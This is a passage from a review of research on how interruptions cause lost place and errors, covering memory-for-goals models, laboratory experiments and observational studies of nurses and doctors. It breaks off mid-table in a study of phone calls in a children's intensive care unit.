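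When a phone call interrupts a nurse who is filling a syringe, the goals of the call become the most active. Except by a chance fluctuation, the suspended goal of filling the syringe can't become more active than they are without a cue. A cue is something in view or in mind that adds to the goal's activation because the nurse has linked the two. The link forms only if she attends to both at about the same time, before leaving the task. The half-filled syringe will help her if she notices it as she puts it down on a tray and sees it again when she returns. It won't help if she dropped it there without looking or if a colleague tidies it away.

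### A worked example

To turn activation into a probability, one can treat the interference level as a fixed threshold. The noise in the model follows a logistic distribution, so

chance of retrieval = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(m − interference level) ÷ s)).

The chance of retrieving a goal is 50% when its activation equals the interference level. In an example with invented numbers, a nurse has retrieved a goal ten times in ten seconds when the telephone rings. The interference level is 0.5 and the noise is 0.3.

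| Situation | n | T | Activation | Chance of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the call | 10 | 10 | 1.15 | 90% |
| After a 30-second call, no rehearsal | 10 | 40 | 0.46 | 47% |
| After a 60-second call, no rehearsal | 10 | 70 | 0.18 | 25% |
| After a 30-second call, five rehearsals | 15 | 40 | 0.86 | 77% |
| After a 30-second call, with a cue that adds 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 0.96 | 82% |

The 30-second call roughly halves the nurse's chance of retrieving the right goal. The example understates the effect in one respect, because it keeps the interference level constant, whereas the call would add new goals and raise it. But a failed retrieval doesn't always lead to an error, because she may realise that she is unsure and start the check again.

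Failed retrievals can explain sequence errors, in which a person skips or repeats a step. A nurse who retrieves the goal she has just completed may repeat the step. If she mistakes a memory of checking the previous patient's drug label for a memory of checking the current one, she may skip the check. The model is much less useful for explaining errors in which a person does the right step wrongly, such as misreading the scale on a syringe. Many of the medication errors that hospital researchers count are of this second kind, or could be of either kind.

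### What the model predicts about interruptions

Longer interruptions should do more harm, but each extra second should add less than the one before. In the example, the first 30 seconds lower the activation by 0.69 and the next 30 by only 0.28.

Demanding interruptions should also do more harm, because they leave less opportunity to rehearse the suspended goal. It is uncertain when people do this rehearsal. In *A Process-Model Account of Task Interruption and Resumption*, Salvucci, Monk and Trafton simulated five rehearsal strategies and compared the results with data from people programming a video recorder. If people rehearsed throughout an interruption, its length would not affect how quickly they resumed, but in the data it did. If they rehearsed only three times before the interruption, as Altmann and Trafton had assumed, its length would matter more than it did. The best fit came from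 six to thirteen rehearsals over a short period. Small errors in the interrupting task suggested that people rehearsed during the first few seconds of that task, though Salvucci and colleagues did not consider the evidence conclusive. If people do rehearse then, a caller who opens with a difficult question will do more harm than one who begins with small talk.

A warning before an interruption should help people resume their task afterwards. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, distinguish two measurable intervals. The interruption lag is the time between the warning and when the person turns to the interruption, such as the few seconds a telephone rings before someone answers. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the first action on the original task. In their experiments the resumption lag averaged 3.8 seconds, twice the usual interval between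 actions. A person who uses the interruption lag to finish a step, or to link the unfinished step to a cue, should have a shorter resumption lag. But a short resumption lag isn't always desirable. A nurse who rereads the label before continuing will be slow to resume, but she is probably safer than one who picks up the syringe at once.

Cues should work only if they are present both before and after the interruption, and they should work better when they point to a single goal. A tray that holds one labelled syringe is a better reminder than a tray of six similar ones. Altmann and Trafton suggest that employers could train people to respond to an alert by looking for a cue. They also note that experienced workers have internal cues, since each step in a familiar procedure reminds them of the next. This may help to explain why the crew of Northwest 255 did not set the flaps. If pilots rely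 on a particular stage of the taxi as a reminder, a crew that is doing other work during that stage loses it.

The last step of a procedure is especially easy to forget when it comes after the main goal is met. These postcompletion errors include leaving the original in the photocopier or the bank card in the cash machine. While a driver still needs petrol, the goal of getting it keeps the associated steps in mind, including replacing the cap. Once the tank is full, the goal no longer helps the driver remember the cap. Signing the chart after giving a drug is a similar step, and an interruption just before it should be particularly risky. Altmann and Trafton concede that people usually remember such steps, and attribute this to a learned link with the previous step. Laboratory researchers have since tested most of these predictions.

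### Other explanations

The problem-state account is based on a different limit. A problem state is an intermediate result that a person holds in mind, such as 3x = 12 on the way to solving 3x − 10 = 2. Borst, Taatgen and colleagues (2010), in *The Neural Correlates of Problem States*, argue that people can hold only one at a time. When a second task requires a problem state, the new one replaces the old one, which the person must later retrieve from long-term memory. Replacing a problem state takes about 200 milliseconds in their model, plus the time to retrieve the old one, and the person may retrieve an outdated one.

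Borst and colleagues based this on a task in which people alternated between subtracting and typing. The hard versions required them to remember whether they had borrowed a ten, or how far they had got in a word they could no longer see. When both tasks were hard, performance was much worse than the difficulty of each would suggest, while listening to a story as they worked had little effect. Taatgen's *When does doing two things at once work?* gives the everyday example of doing mental arithmetic while remembering a route. Both activities need the problem state, although neither occupies the eyes or hands.

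This account and the memory-for-goals model make different predictions about some interruptions. If a nurse halfway through a dose calculation has to listen to a one-minute announcement, her intermediate result should survive under the problem-state account, provided that listening requires no problem state. Under the memory-for-goals model, it fades unless she rehearses it. If a colleague instead asks her to check a sum that takes five seconds, the memory-for-goals model predicts little decay, but the problem-state account predicts that the sum will displace her result immediately. Both accounts imply that she should write the result down. For Borst and colleagues, the note removes the need for a problem state, and for Altmann and Trafton, it is an excellent cue.

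The two accounts are also compatible. Salvucci and colleagues treat the problem state as what a person has to rehearse and retrieve, and use memory-for-goals equations to calculate how quickly it fades. On this combined view, people start to lose their place when the problem state is displaced, and decay makes the loss worse. This seems more plausible than either account alone, because 200 milliseconds is far less than the extra time of about two seconds that Altmann and Trafton measured, although the tasks were different.

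Research on task switching offers a third explanation. People are slower when they switch from one simple task to another, for example from judging whether a digit is odd to judging whether it is large. Some psychologists attribute this delay to the time needed to prepare for the new task, and others to leftover activation from the old one. The delay should occur at every switch, however brief the interruption, even if people remember their place. It usually lasts a fraction of a second, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for a long resumption lag.

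People may also suppress the old task when they switch, and then have to overcome this suppression when they go back. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues tested this idea in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023). If people suppress the step they were on, they should be slow to do the same step again after the interruption. In three experiments they were faster at it than at a different step, which suggests that the old step had stayed active. This favours memory for goals, but Hirsch and colleagues could not exclude suppression altogether, and their interruptions slowed people down without causing more errors. Altmann and Trafton had also acknowledged that their model could not explain why people in other studies found it harder to return to a task they had just left.

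Prospective memory is memory for things one intends to do later, such as posting a letter on the way home. An interrupted person has to remember to go back to the task, so theories of prospective memory are best suited to cases in which somebody never resumes it. A nurse who takes a call and then walks straight to another patient might still know exactly which step came next in the first patient's medication if someone reminded her. A reminder to return to bed 4 would solve her problem, but it would do little for a nurse who has returned to bed 4 and cannot remember whether she has already added the drug to the bag. The second nurse needs a cue that shows which steps she has completed.

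Altmann and Trafton noted in 2004 that people might take time to resume a task simply because they have to take in a complicated screen again, which would have little to do with memory. In that case, the resumption lag should depend on how complex the display is, whereas if memory is the cause, it should depend on how much the person had in mind. Their own task had a complex display and also gave people a lot to keep in mind, so it couldn't separate the two explanations.

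The distinction matters for supervision because a pump's situation, unlike a syringe's, may change while the nurse is away. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, asked 110 people to track moving dots, which kept moving out of sight during interruptions of up to 30 seconds. People with better working memory identified the dots more accurately after interruptions of every length. But after 15 or 30 seconds, people who were good at visual search resumed fastest, and working memory made no measurable difference to speed.

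Labonté and Vachon doubt that anybody forgot the goal of following the dots, and they conclude that people have to reconstruct the situation as well as remember it. Their dots moved slowly, so the old positions were still a useful guide. After a longer absence from a faster system, a supervisor's memory might be worth very little, and a display that summarised what had changed would probably help more than a reminder of the last step. (Failing to notice a rare fault while watching is a separate problem, with its own theories of sustained attention.)

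### Workload, fatigue and the decision to interrupt

The memory-for-goals equations include workload only indirectly, through how often goals arrive. Doubling that rate raises the interference level by about 0.35, which in the worked example would reduce the chance of retrieval after a 30-second call from 47% to about a fifth. This may partly explain why busy people lose their place, but the equations don't cover stress, fatigue or the difficulty of each step. One could represent a tired nurse with more noise or slower retrieval, but Altmann and Trafton used the same values for everyone, so their model can't show how much worse an interruption is at the end of a night shift.

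The model also begins once the interruption has happened. In practice somebody first decides to interrupt, and the other person may postpone or refuse, as some of the nurses whom Hong and Lee observed did. Knight, Palada and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions*, examined both decisions with a model that has two equations of the same form:

chance of interrupting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−[α + β(b − c)]))

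chance of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−[γ + δ(b − c)]))

The benefit b is the time pressure on the person who wants help, and the cost c is the time pressure on the person who would give it. Time pressure is the time needed for the remaining work divided by the time left. The biases α and γ measure a general tendency to interrupt or accept, and the sensitivities β and δ measure how much weight people give to the difference between benefit and cost. Suppose two nurses each have 10 minutes left. The one who wants help has 12 minutes of work (a time pressure of 1.2), and her colleague has 6 minutes of work (0.6). With a bias of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, the colleague accepts an interruption 65% of the time. If their workloads are swapped, the colleague accepts 35% of the time.

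In the experiment, 312 people, mostly psychology students, played a nurse preparing two patients to leave intensive care. A computer played the other nurse. Participants answered questions about vital signs, medicines and discharge forms, and sometimes needed help from the other nurse or were asked to give it. They could see both nurses' progress and deadlines.

Participants chose to interrupt 88% of the time and accepted 72% of requests. The equation for accepting requests worked well because participants were more willing to help when the other nurse was under more pressure than they were. The equation for interrupting did less well than an alternative in which rising time pressure could first increase and then reduce the chance of interrupting. Participants usually interrupted unless the other nurse was under very high pressure.

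People who had made little progress were also more likely to accept an interruption when time was short. Knight and colleagues suggest that these participants knew they would miss the deadline anyway. A nurse who reasoned this way would take on extra work, and a greater risk of error, when already behind and short of time.

The experiment's design partly explains the high percentages. Participants could put off interrupting by switching to their other patient, but if both patients needed the colleague's help, they couldn't continue without it. Refusing a request gave them only a short break, because the simulated nurse could ask again every 11 seconds. The request also covered the question they were working on, so it had already disturbed them by the time they decided whether to accept. The deadlines were weak because participants could carry on after missing them, and everyone with the shortest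 deadline did. The experiment also didn't vary the importance of the tasks, which a real nurse would surely consider before interrupting a colleague.

Knight and colleagues recommend repeating the study with nurses, pilots or air traffic controllers. If trained staff show the same bias, a restriction that lets colleagues decide whether their question is urgent will probably stop fewer interruptions than its designers expect. Letting the busy person decide might work better, provided she can see how urgent the request is without stopping to ask.

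## Laboratory experiments on interruption

The memory-for-goals model implies that even a short interruption can make people lose their place. This is hard to test on everyday tasks because people seldom make mistakes in them. When Botvinick and Bylsma studied interruptions in coffee-making, they needed 50 cups to get enough errors to analyse. Most researchers instead use artificial tasks with many steps and few reminders. These produce plenty of errors, but their error rates are poor estimates of how often a nurse or a pilot would make a mistake.

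### Three seconds of typing

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave 300 students a task with seven steps, ordered by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. The screen showed a letter and a digit in varying colours, styles and positions, and each step required a choice about one feature. At U, the student decided whether a character was underlined or italic, at N whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. After L, the student went back to U.

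Nothing on the screen shows which step comes next. Each answer has its own key, so a student who presses the key for "red" when N is due must have thought the step was R. This lets the researchers separate sequence errors from wrong answers at the right step.

About every six steps, the computer replaced the task with a short code to type. For 200 students the code had four characters and took 4.4 seconds on average. For the other 100 it had two letters and took 2.8 seconds. The longer interruptions roughly tripled the rate of sequence errors, from 1.8% on later steps to 5.8% on steps straight after an interruption. The shorter ones roughly doubled it, from 2.0% to 4.3%. This amounts to one extra error for about every 25 of the longer interruptions and every 43 of the shorter ones.

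The rate of wrong-step errors was back to normal by the second step after an interruption. Wrong answers at the right step did not increase, so the interruptions do not seem to have made students less attentive in general. Students also resumed without much hesitation, even in the wrong place. The first step took 3.04 seconds after the longer interruptions instead of 2.73, and there was no measurable delay after the shorter ones.

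The shorter interruptions lasted about as long as one step of the task, so memory fading over time can't fully explain the errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that each step brings the next one to mind while a person attends to it, and that an interruption breaks this link. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, though skipping was more common at other times. If the same is true of nurses, checks of interrupted work should cover doses given twice as well as doses missed.

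Interruptions still accounted for a minority of the errors. Each student in the group with longer interruptions did about 264 steps, 40 of them straight after an interruption. The published rates imply that each student made about six sequence errors, and that removing every interruption would have prevented one or two of them. The absolute rates also depend on the instructions, because the researchers asked students who scored above 90% to go faster, which a hospital would not ask of a nurse who got 95% of doses right.

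### Longer and harder interruptions

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) measured how the length of an interruption affects the resumption lag. Students programmed a simulated video recorder for a few seconds at a time, then the screen switched to a task where they followed a moving aeroplane with the mouse. In the first experiment, 12 students took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when there were no interruptions.

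A second experiment, also with 12 students, used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. The average lags closely fitted the curve

resumption lag = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length of interruption in seconds),

where the lag is in milliseconds. This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58 seconds, so the first ten extra seconds cost as much as the next 45. Monk and colleagues put the point where the curve begins to flatten at between 13 and 23 seconds, although with so few students this is only a rough estimate.

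The curve may explain why earlier researchers found that the length of an interruption made no difference. Gillie and Broadbent, for example, used interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, both on the flatter part of the curve. They also measured overall performance, which can hide a delay of a fraction of a second. Such a short delay would hardly matter in most jobs, but longer interruptions also led to more errors. Students departed from their usual order of steps after 2% of the 3-second interruptions and about 10% of the 38- and 58-second ones.

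In the third experiment, 36 students had one of three kinds of interruption. Some saw a blank screen, some tracked the aeroplane, and some heard a series of letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The lag was 1.32 seconds after the blank screen, 1.61 after tracking and 1.79 after the letter task. The type of interruption had a large effect, accounting for 55% of the variation left after setting other factors aside (partial eta squared of 0.55). The letter task also led to errors after 6% of interruptions, compared with 1% to 2% for the others. Each extra second of the letter task added 39 milliseconds to the lag, compared with 11 for the blank screen.

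These results fit the idea that people rehearse their place when an interruption leaves them free to do so. Rehearsal did not fully protect them, since the lag still grew with time when they had nothing else to do. The effect of length is also less consistent than the curve suggests. The length of the tracking task had no statistically significant effect in the third experiment, although it had had a clear effect twice before.

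### A warning and a change of colours

In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested whether people resume a task faster after an interruption if they have a moment to prepare. Students solved puzzles by moving five coloured discs between three pegs to match a picture. After the third move of a six-move solution, a mood questionnaire interrupted them for about six seconds. The researchers then timed the fourth move. The table gives the averages for the 21 students in the main comparison.

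| What happened after the third move | Time for the fourth move |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 3.50 s |
| Questionnaire covered the screen at once | 6.65 s |
| Screen froze for two seconds, then questionnaire covered it | 4.81 s |
| Questionnaire appeared in a corner, puzzle still in view | 4.91 s |

The partial eta squared was 0.35. A two-second pause helped about as much as leaving the puzzle in view throughout, which suggests that the benefit comes from having time to take in the situation before leaving it. But the pause took slightly more time than it saved. Interruptions did not affect accuracy in these puzzles either, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that a pause would prevent errors. The form of a warning may also matter, since performance got worse in a pilot study when Hodgetts and Jones announced the interruption by changing the background colour.

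In further experiments they rearranged the colours of the discs during the interruption and changed the target picture to match, so the same moves still solved the puzzle. Among 25 students, this raised the time for the next move from 4.83 to 5.69 seconds (partial eta squared was 0.50 for the whole comparison, which included uninterrupted moves). Changing only the colour of the pegs, which has no bearing on the solution, did not affect the time.

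A final experiment with 38 students combined the two manipulations. A three-second pause before the questionnaire made students faster only if the discs kept their colours (partial eta squared 0.12). This supports the memory-for-goals account, in which people use the pause to link their next move to something they will see again. Hodgetts and Jones acknowledge that students who saw new colours may instead have taken longer because they checked the target picture again. Under either explanation, rearranging a colleague's half-finished work is likely to slow them down.

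### Forgetting to clean the doughnut machine

Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, used a simulated doughnut machine to test the memory-for-goals model's prediction about forgotten final steps. Students set five compartments in a fixed order, switching each one on with a selector button before using it. They then started the machine, read a report on the doughnuts it had made, and had to clean it before turning to a second computer for the next order. Each interruption was 75 seconds of mental arithmetic. The machine cleared each compartment's settings once the student had confirmed them, so the display did not show how far the student had got.

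The first experiment had usable data from 31 participants, who cleaned the machine after every order. The second had data from 34, who had to clean it after only a third of orders, when a message at the start told them to.

| Error | Interruption just before the step | Interruption earlier | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot to clean, first experiment | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Forgot to clean, second experiment | 41.2% | 17.6% | 23.5% |
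| Wrong step in the sequence, first experiment | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Wrong step in the sequence, second experiment | 48.5% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Forgot the selector, first experiment | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Forgot the selector, second experiment | 1.8% | 11.5% | 4.9% |

In the first experiment, students forgot to clean more than three times as often when they were interrupted just before that step. The standardised difference, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores, was 0.79, a fairly large effect. In the second experiment it was 0.48 compared with no interruption and 0.64 compared with an earlier interruption. Earlier interruptions did not detectably increase forgetting, presumably because students who had found their place again still had the preceding step to remind them to clean.

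However, the last step was about as sensitive to interruption as the middle of the sequence. In the first experiment, an interruption added about 21 percentage points to the rate of forgetting to clean and 22 points to the rate of errors in the middle of the sequence. The last step differs in that people often forget it even when nobody interrupts them. A rule that protected only the end of a procedure from interruption would therefore miss much of the risk, and a reminder at the end would be useful even without interruptions.

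### Interruptions throughout a session

In most of these experiments interruptions were fairly frequent, but the researchers did not compare different frequencies. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (Radović, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 89 students doing a five-step task similar to UNRAVEL. Each student completed the five steps 96 times, and during each interruption they sorted ten letters into vowels and consonants. One group had 24 interruptions in total, two groups had 72 and one had 214. The table compares the groups with the fewest and most interruptions, and its last row multiplies the error rate by the number of interruptions.

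| | 24 interruptions | 214 interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence errors straight after an interruption | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| Time for the first step after an interruption | 2.34 s | 1.68 s |
| Time for an uninterrupted step | 1.05 s | 1.46 s |
| Errors after interruptions, per student | about 3 | about 9 |

Students who were interrupted often resumed faster and more accurately, but they were almost 40% slower during uninterrupted work. Sequence errors in uninterrupted work stayed below 1% in every group. Only the group with 214 interruptions slowed down, so the effect may begin above a certain number of interruptions.

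Practice accounted for part of these differences. When Radović and colleagues compared only the first 23 interruptions in each group, the difference in resumption time was no longer significant, but the difference in errors remained (14.2% against 4.9%). In a similar comparison of the first 24 uninterrupted tasks, the slowing was half as large but still present. The researchers conclude that people who expect interruptions prepare for them all the time, for example by making more effort to remember their place. This preparation helps when an interruption comes but is otherwise wasted. Under the memory-for-goals model, frequent retrieval of the task's goals should also have sped up the uninterrupted work.

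Each interruption may do less harm to people who are interrupted all day than experiments with rare interruptions suggest. But these people would still make more errors overall because they are interrupted much more often. Radović and colleagues recommend training people to cope with interruptions instead of giving priority to eliminating them. Their results support adding training, but the total number of errors is a good reason to keep reducing interruptions too.

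The results also suggest that a restriction will reduce errors proportionally less than it reduces interruptions. Going from 214 interruptions to 24 removes 89% of them, but errors fall by only about 60% if each remaining interruption becomes as harmful as it was for the first group. Comparing interrupted with uninterrupted work on a busy ward could also underestimate the effect of interruptions, because even the uninterrupted work may be slower there than on a quiet ward. These inferences extrapolate from a 90-minute session, which is too short to measure the effect of fatigue at the end of a long shift.

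### Doctors diagnosing patients

Other researchers have interrupted doctors and found little or no loss of accuracy. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in Saudi Arabia with residents (doctors training in a specialty). The residents read descriptions of real patients and typed the most likely diagnosis.

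In the first experiment, a word puzzle or an anagram interrupted the doctors after 15 seconds of reading in every other case, and they then saw the whole case again. When this had no clear effect, the researchers made the interruptions more realistic and put one in every case. Between reading the patient's history and seeing the test results, the doctor had to write a reply to a colleague, such as an intern unsure about another patient's diagnosis. The doctor could not go back to the history afterward. The third experiment added time pressure with a display that showed every doctor as behind schedule, regardless of their actual speed.

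| Experiment | Doctors | Accuracy, interrupted / not | Seconds per case, interrupted / not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, case shown again | 42 | 0.88 / 0.91 (out of 2) | 388 / 319 |
| Colleagues' questions, history not shown again | 78 | 0.95 / 0.94 (out of 2) | 699 / 505 |
| The same, with time pressure | 30 | 0.42 / 0.37 (out of 1) | 98 / 82 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Times differed significantly only in the second experiment, and Alajaji and colleagues do not say whether those times include writing the replies. An earlier experiment by Sandra Monteiro, Sherbino and others similarly showed slower responses but no loss of accuracy.

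These results make a large effect unlikely in this kind of test, but a smaller one is still possible. For the second experiment, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of interruptions from about 0.15 points worse to 0.17 points better. At the lower end, interruptions would reduce the average score by 16%. An increase in errors of two to four percentage points, as in the UNRAVEL experiments, would probably have gone undetected.

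Soares, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, studied a common interruption in emergency departments. When a patient arrives with chest pain, a doctor must quickly check an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a heart attack that needs immediate treatment. In the simulation, 35 emergency doctors watched videos of a medical student presenting patients. Every minute the video stopped and they had 15 seconds to read an ECG, an X-ray or a set of laboratory results. Later they watched other videos without interruption, then read a second set of results with no time limit.

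Accuracy on the ECGs was 89% with switching and 91% without (p = 0.21). The gap was small even though the doctors had an advantage without switching, since they had already practised and could take their time. They caught about the same share of heart attacks in both conditions (82% and 81%), but false alarms may have been more common with switching. The false alarm rate was 10% with switching and 3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Accuracy on the ECGs that doctors felt unsure about was also lower with switching.

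In this experiment, the ECG was the interruption and listening to the student was the interrupted task, so the experiment does not test whether people can resume a task. Soares and colleagues also tested the doctors' memory of the presentations, but they report only that the scores did not predict accuracy on the ECGs. They do not compare memory scores with and without interruptions, though the memory-for-goals model would predict lower scores after interruptions.

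### Why diagnosis might be less vulnerable

Diagnosis may hold up better because it does not depend on remembering one's place in a fixed sequence. The best support for this comes from the UNRAVEL experiments and those of Radović and colleagues, in which interruptions led students to do the wrong step but did not make them worse at the step itself. These comparisons involve the same people doing the same task, so differences in skill or motivation can't explain the result.

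The distinction between procedures and judgement does not fully predict which tasks interruptions harm, though. Pressing the selector on the doughnut machine was part of a procedure, but interruptions did not make students forget it more often. Li and colleagues suggest that the students recalled this step as a fact about the machine instead of relying on the previous step as a reminder. Monk and colleagues cite an experiment by Speier, Valacich and Vessey in which interruptions helped people with simple decisions but hindered them with complex ones. Interruptions may instead harm whatever a person has to remember until the task resumes, and a doctor who has already formed a provisional diagnosis has only that diagnosis to remember.

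Expertise is a weaker explanation on this evidence. Less experienced residents were no more affected than the others in the first two diagnostic experiments. In the ECG study, the eight interns scored 82% with switching and 88% without, while senior doctors scored 93% and 94%, but the interns' difference could easily be due to chance. Knowing a sequence well is evidently not enough protection, because students in the UNRAVEL experiments made errors after interruptions even though they could all spell the word. Radović and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Altmann and Hambrick in which practice increased errors after interruptions, possibly because practised people move from step to step with less thought and so have less information for finding their place when they return.

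Information left in view clearly helps people resume. It could explain the result of the first diagnostic experiment, in which the doctors could reread the case. It explains the second less well, because accuracy still did not fall when the history was no longer visible. However, the test results came after the interruption and may have been enough for a diagnosis. The display probably also explains why interruptions mainly slowed people down in some tasks and mainly made them less accurate in others. The video recorder kept the cursor and the selected buttons as the student had left them, so the next step could be worked out by looking, whereas the UNRAVEL screen gave no sign of which step came next. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have the same skilled workers do both a procedure and a diagnosis, with and without a record of their progress.

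### From students to skilled workers

The laboratory tasks prevent people from using many of the methods they would use at work to avoid errors. Four students in the study by Radović and colleagues kept their place by resting their fingers on the right keys, and the researchers excluded their data because the experiment was about memory. A nurse who kept her place on a chart with a finger would be working sensibly. The students also could not finish a step before turning to the interruption, ask the other person to wait, or have a colleague check the result. The laboratory error rates may therefore overestimate how often skilled workers make errors.

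Other differences suggest the opposite. Real interruptions can last many minutes and contain further interruptions, and a patient's condition may change before the nurse returns. She may also be preparing similar drugs for several patients, which gives her more chances to confuse one memory with another. The interrupted nurses in the simulated chemotherapy clinic made errors despite their professional training.

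The error rates therefore should not be applied to hospitals or cockpits, but the pattern is more likely to hold there because it recurs across several tasks. The risk should be greatest where the order of steps matters and a completed step leaves no trace. For example, a bag of clear fluid looks the same before and after a nurse adds a colourless drug. If she labelled the bag immediately, she could check the label when she returned from an interruption.

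Supervising a machine only partly resembles these tasks. A programmer answering an AI agent's approval prompts is more like the doctors who had to break off from another task to make a quick judgement about an ECG. The doctors did almost as well as when they had no other task, but they had years of training in reading ECGs, and their accuracy dropped on the ones they found uncertain.

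## Observational studies of interruption at work

Laboratory experiments show that an interruption can make people lose their place, but not how often this leads to errors at work. To find out, researchers have followed nurses, doctors and pilots through ordinary shifts, or used the records that hospital phones and scanners produce automatically. The resulting error rates are more realistic, but the interruptions are not assigned at random, so interrupted work may differ from uninterrupted work in other ways.

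### Drug rounds in Sydney

The usual starting point is *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, a study of Sydney nurses by Westbrook, Woods and colleagues. Researchers spent 505 hours shadowing 98 nurses, who gave 4,271 doses to 720 patients on six wards. According to a summary from Macquarie University, the observer used a handheld computer to record the drug, the steps the nurse followed and every interruption. The observer recorded procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity, on the spot. The team later compared the observer's notes with the patient's chart to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

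Interruptions occurred in 53.1% of administrations. The table compares doses that had none with the small group that had three.

| | No interruption (2,005 doses) | Three interruptions (about 175 doses) | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one procedural failure | 69.6% | 84.6% | 15.0 points | 22% |
| At least one clinical error | 25.3% | 38.9% | 13.6 points | 54% |

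In the statistical model, each interruption was associated with 12.1% more procedural failures and 12.7% more clinical errors. Errors also became more severe as interruptions increased. The estimated risk of a major error after four interruptions was 4.7%, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (2.9% to 7.4%).

The published counts do not show such a steady increase. Of the 2,091 interrupted doses outside the table, most of which presumably had one or two interruptions, 492 (23.5%) had a clinical error. A constant 12.7% increase per interruption would have produced error rates of about 28.5% after one interruption and 32% after two. The model adjusts for other factors, so it need not match the raw counts exactly.

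Perhaps experienced nurses can cope with one or two interruptions. Colleagues may also interrupt less when a nurse is clearly concentrating on a difficult drug. If so, the doses with one or two interruptions would have been easier than average, and the raw counts would understate the harm.

Either way, interruptions can't account for most of the errors in Sydney. If every dose had had the same error rate as the uninterrupted ones, about 1,080 doses would have contained a clinical error, compared with the actual 1,067, and 2,972 would have had a procedural failure instead of 3,177, or 6% fewer. According to the Macquarie summary, interruptions are "only one contributor to errors".

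The more experienced Sydney nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors, and they had more procedural failures. This may be because they took shortcuts that had never caused them trouble, but the study can't establish the cause.

### Prescribing in an emergency department

In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) shadowed 36 emergency physicians in a Sydney hospital for 120 hours. The doctors were interrupted 7.9 times an hour overall and 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. They were also doing a second task during 20% of their prescribing time, compared with 5% of their time overall.

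During the observations, 28 of the doctors wrote 239 medication orders. A pharmacist who had not seen the observers' records found 208 errors in the orders. Most (181) were legal or procedural, such as an unapproved abbreviation or a missing maximum dose. The other 27 were clinical, such as an order for 50 milligrams of thyroxine that should have been 50 micrograms. The doctors also reported how they had slept in the previous 24 hours and took a working memory test in which they remembered letters while checking sums.

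The table gives rate ratios and their 95% confidence intervals. A rate ratio is the error rate with a factor present divided by the rate without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| | Clinical errors | Legal or procedural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted while prescribing | 2.82 (1.23–6.49) | 1.08 (0.77–1.51) |
| Multitasking while prescribing | 1.91 (0.79–4.65) | 1.86 (1.35–2.56) |
| Less sleep than usual | 16.44 (4.84–55.81) | 1.33 (0.76–2.30) |
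| Ten more points (out of 75) on the memory test | 0.81 (0.71–0.92) | 0.81 (0.76–0.87) |

The paper's abstract reports 2.82 for interruptions and 1.86 for multitasking but omits that these figures refer to different kinds of error. Interruptions were associated with more clinical errors but with no detectable difference in other errors. Westbrook and colleagues (2018) suggest that this is because choosing the right drug takes more thought than writing the order correctly. This explanation is plausible and fits the idea that an interruption disrupts whatever a person has to keep in mind.

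They also describe multitasking as linked to procedural errors but not to clinical ones. This distinction is less convincing because the two ratios are almost identical. Only the ratio for procedural errors is statistically significant, because there were far more of those errors to analyse. *Multitasking behaviors and provider outcomes in emergency department physicians*, which reports two later observational studies, calls the wider evidence linking multitasking to errors inconsistent.

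The model for clinical errors estimated ten quantities from only 27 errors, and some of the results are hard to believe. The estimated error rate for the most junior doctors was 56 times that for consultants, with an interval from 4 to 761. The sixteenfold increase after poor sleep comes from the same model. Doctors reported less sleep than usual in only 11 sessions, when they had slept an average of 5.6 hours instead of 6.7. Tired doctors probably do make more mistakes, but losing about an hour of sleep is unlikely to increase errors this much.

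The reviewers rated 196 of the 208 errors as insignificant or minor and the other 12 as moderate. Of those 12, 11 were clinical errors.

### Phone calls in a children's intensive care unit

Bonafide and colleagues used records instead of observers to study a children's intensive care unit where each nurse carried a hospital mobile phone and scanned a barcode before giving a drug. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study finds mobile interruptions and medication administration errors at PICU* (2020), they matched the phone records to 238,540 attempts by 257 nurses to give medication to 3,308 patients over 14 months. They counted an attempt as interrupted if a call had come in during the previous ten minutes. They counted an error if staff reported a mistake or if the scanner gave an alert because the patient had no active order for that drug.

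The error rate was 3.1% without a call and 3.7% with one. The relative increase is 19%, but the absolute increase is only 0.6 percentage points, or about one extra error per 167 attempts that followed a call. With so many attempts, even a difference this small is unlikely to be due to chance.

The average hides large differences between shifts. The table shows the odds ratio for an error after a call, again with 95% confidence intervals.

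| | Six months' experience or more in the unit | Less than six months |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 1.02 (0.92–1.13) | 1.22 (1.00–1.47) |
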